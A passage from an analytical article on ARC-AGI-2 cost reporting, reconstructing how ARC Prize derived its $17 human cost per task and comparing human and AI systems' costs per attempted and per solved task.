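| 16 solved test pairs | $11 | $13 |
| 20 attempted tasks | $9 | $11 |

Only the first row reaches $17, so ARC Prize probably divided its payments by the number of tasks people solved. The match is loose, because $17 is at the top of that row's range. One likely reason is that 12.3 solved tasks per session is slightly too high, since someone who solved only one of a task's two test pairs had not completed the task and probably got no bonus for it. With 11 solved tasks per session, the range becomes $15 to $19. ARC Prize also published the $17 figure in March 2025, two months before the study ended, so it can't include the last sessions.

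### The lower estimates

ARC Prize had given a much lower figure three months earlier. In its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that you could pay a person roughly $5 per task, adding "we know, we did that". The first round of the ARC-AGI-2 study was finished or under way by then, and it paid a $5 bonus. The earlier figure may be that bonus without the attendance fee, though the post doesn't explain it.

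When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it estimated that people could do the tasks for as little as $2 to $5 each, but it reported $17 because that was the figure from its data.

The $2 to $5 estimate is reasonable if people are treated as hired workers. Testers solved about 12.3 tasks per 90-minute session, or one every 7.3 minutes, including time spent on the tutorial and failed puzzles. At that pace, $2 per solved task corresponds to a wage of about $16 an hour, and $5 to about $41. The testers earned $118 to $141 an hour.

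The H-ARC study paid its Mechanical Turk workers less, at $10 to $11 for five ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or about $3.50 per solved evaluation task. But those puzzles were supposed to be easier, and lower-paid testers might have given up sooner on ARC-AGI-2.

So the $17 makes people look more expensive than they need to be, which works against ARC Prize's argument that people solve these puzzles more efficiently than machines.

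### Why the leaderboard shows cost at all

ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task. The foundation added cost because a program with unlimited time and money could eventually solve the puzzles by brute-force search and score as well as one that found the rules quickly.

OpenAI's o3-preview scored much higher on ARC-AGI-1 with a larger budget. Its cheaper configuration scored 76% using 6 samples per task, at $26 per task by ARC Prize's current estimate. The more expensive one scored 88% using 1,024 samples per task, at $4,560 per task, and used 172 times as much computing power. After this test, ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of its reporting.

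According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each line on the chart joins one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. The lines typically flatten as the model spends longer thinking. The chart leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, or about $83 per task across 120 tasks.

ARC Prize chose dollars as the most direct way to compare people with AI. But Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns a different kind of efficiency, learning from little experience, which doesn't improve when a system's owner cuts its price.

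ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition by counting actions. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize explains that cost measures the computing resources a system uses, while the number of actions measures how much experience of a game it needs. Experience can't be measured this way on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles, because every solver sees the same few examples, so cost serves as a stand-in.

### A group's score and one person's cost

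The human point on the chart, at 100% and $17, combines two mismatched numbers. The 100% is the whole panel's score, while the $17 is roughly what ARC Prize paid for one person to solve one task.

By the same reconstruction, ARC Prize paid its testers $177 to $212 per session, or $91,000 to $109,000 in total. That is $64 to $77 for each of the 1,417 candidate tasks. The whole panel should therefore be plotted at 100% and about $70, and the average tester at 60% and $9 to $11, the cost per attempted task.

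In defence of the $17, a buyer who wants a puzzle solved doesn't need the whole panel. They could hire one person after another and stop at the first success, provided they can recognise a correct answer. Suppose the fee comes to *f* dollars per attempted task and each person solves the task with probability *p*. On average it takes 1/*p* people to get a solution, and only the successful one earns the bonus, so the expected cost is

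*f*/*p* + $5.

At about 20 attempted tasks per session, *f* is between $5.75 and $7.50. For a task that 60% of people solve, the formula gives $15 to $17.50, close to ARC Prize's figure. For a task that only 20% solve, it gives $34 to $43, and more if people spend longer on hard puzzles. A score of 100% requires solving the hard tasks too, so $17 is a fair price for a typical solution but too low per task for a complete set.

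The launch table also applies the $17 to ARC-AGI-1, because it has a single cost column for both benchmarks and lists $17 beside both the panel score and the average score. The ARC-AGI-1 average appears to come from the Mechanical Turk workers, who cost about $2 per task. ARC Prize seems to have applied the cost of its own study to people who did not take part in it.

### Solved tasks and attempted tasks

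ARC Prize calculates AI costs differently. It divides what a system spent on the whole test by the number of tasks, including those it failed. The cheaper o3-preview run cost $2,680 for 100 tasks, which is given as $26 per task in the table and $27 in the text of the post. The cost per solved task was about $35.

If the reconstruction is right, the human cost of $17 is per task solved, while the AI figures are per task attempted, which makes people look more expensive by comparison. Calculated the same way as the AI figures, the average tester cost $9 to $11 per task. Alternatively, dividing an AI system's cost per task by its score gives its approximate cost per solution. The result is only approximate because AI systems get partial credit for some tasks, but the conversion makes a large difference when the score is low. A system that spends $1 per task and solves one task in ten has spent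 $10 per solution.

### Wages, prices and training

The two dollar figures also cover different things. ARC Prize's attendance fee paid people to travel to a venue and spend an afternoon or evening there. An AI company charges for its model by the token (a short piece of text) and makes it available at any hour. Recruitment belongs in the human figure if the comparison is about what it costs to get a puzzle solved today, but it has little to do with how efficiently people think. In the December 2024 post, Chollet noted that a person solving a task uses only a few cents' worth of energy.

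An AI system's price can also change while its behaviour stays the same. When ARC Prize recorded the o3-preview results, OpenAI had not set a public price for the model. In March 2025 the foundation estimated its cost at about $200 per task, using the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The run had used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks, so the new estimate was about $27 per task. This lowered o3-preview's estimated cost from nearly twelve times the human $17 to less than twice.

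The corrections are incomplete. ARC Prize's table still lists $167 per task for the cheaper configuration on the public tasks, although its token count implies about $22 at the new price. The ARC-AGI-2 paper, revised in January 2026, still lists the $200 figure.

Ordinary price cuts have a smaller effect. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If a system used the same number of tokens at the lower price, its cost per task on ARC Prize's chart would fall by 20%.

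None of these figures includes the full cost of training. This seems fair for a general-purpose model, because its developer spreads that cost over all its users and 120 puzzles are a tiny part of what the model does. The human figure also leaves out the cost of the testers' schooling. The omission matters more for systems built or trained for these puzzles, because that work happens before the test and isn't included in the cost per task. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 contest, a team called NVARC, relied heavily on artificially generated training data.

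The per-task costs that ARC Prize lists for contest entries are probably the contest's spending limit divided by the number of tasks, so an entry that finished early may have cost less. NVARC's listed cost is $0.20 per task. Contest entries run on the competition site's computers with a budget of about $50, and according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a run covers 240 tasks, the semi-private and private sets together. That comes to $0.21 per task. The 2024 winner's listed cost of $0.25 per task fits the same pattern, since the budget that year was about half as large, for 100 private tasks.

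### How AI compares

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, people beat o3-preview on both score and cost. ARC Prize estimated o3-preview's score at about 4%, based on old tasks carried over into the new benchmark, and listed its cost at $200 per task. Systems that cost less than a dollar per task scored at most 3%.

By the end of 2025, AI systems had become much better and sometimes much cheaper. NVARC won that year's contest with 24% on the private set. On the semi-private set, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Chollet and colleagues also verified a version that used software from the company Poetiq to check and improve its answers repeatedly. It scored 54% but cost $31 per task. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, about a sixteenth of the cost of Poetiq's Gemini system.

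Poetiq later combined its software with GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes this as the first result above the human average of 60%, but ARC Prize's human average is for the semi-private set.

Cheap models reached the average a few months later. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that in July 2026 the Chinese model scored 61.4% on the semi-private set at its highest reasoning effort, for $0.04 per task. At lower effort settings, it scored 46% and 56%.

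| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, cheaper configuration (estimates at launch) | about 4% | $200 | about $5,000 |
| NVARC, 2025 contest winner (private set) | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
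| Average human tester (costs reconstructed) | 60% | $9–11 | $14–17 |

The choice of human cost figure matters for some of these systems. GPT-5.2 costs far less per solved task than a tester at $17, but about the same as a person at $2 to $5. Poetiq's version of Gemini costs more than a person at either figure, and the choice changes only the size of the gap. The choice makes no practical difference for the DeepSeek model, which scores about as well as the average tester. Even a person who solved puzzles for $2 each would cost about 30 times as much per solution.

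A low cost per task means little if a program solves few of the tasks. Case and Danger's program AlexNot, which uses no neural networks, costs $0.000035 per task but solves only 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks. Spending more on it would not necessarily help with the rest. Someone who needs the answer may still be better off paying $17 to a person who can solve the puzzle.

The best AI scores are now far above the human average. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores without costs, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8%, which is equivalent to missing five tasks out of 120.

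The contest results of December 2026 are more informative about cost, because entrants work within a fixed computing budget and without internet access. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that better engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. By December, according to Faisal, four teams had passed 85% on the private set. The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports.

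Neither article gives a cost per task for Chen's system. If the budget and the number of tasks were the same as in 2025, the cost was at most about $0.21 per task, roughly a tenth of ARC Prize's lowest estimate for a person. That figure excludes whatever Chen spent developing and training the system beforehand.
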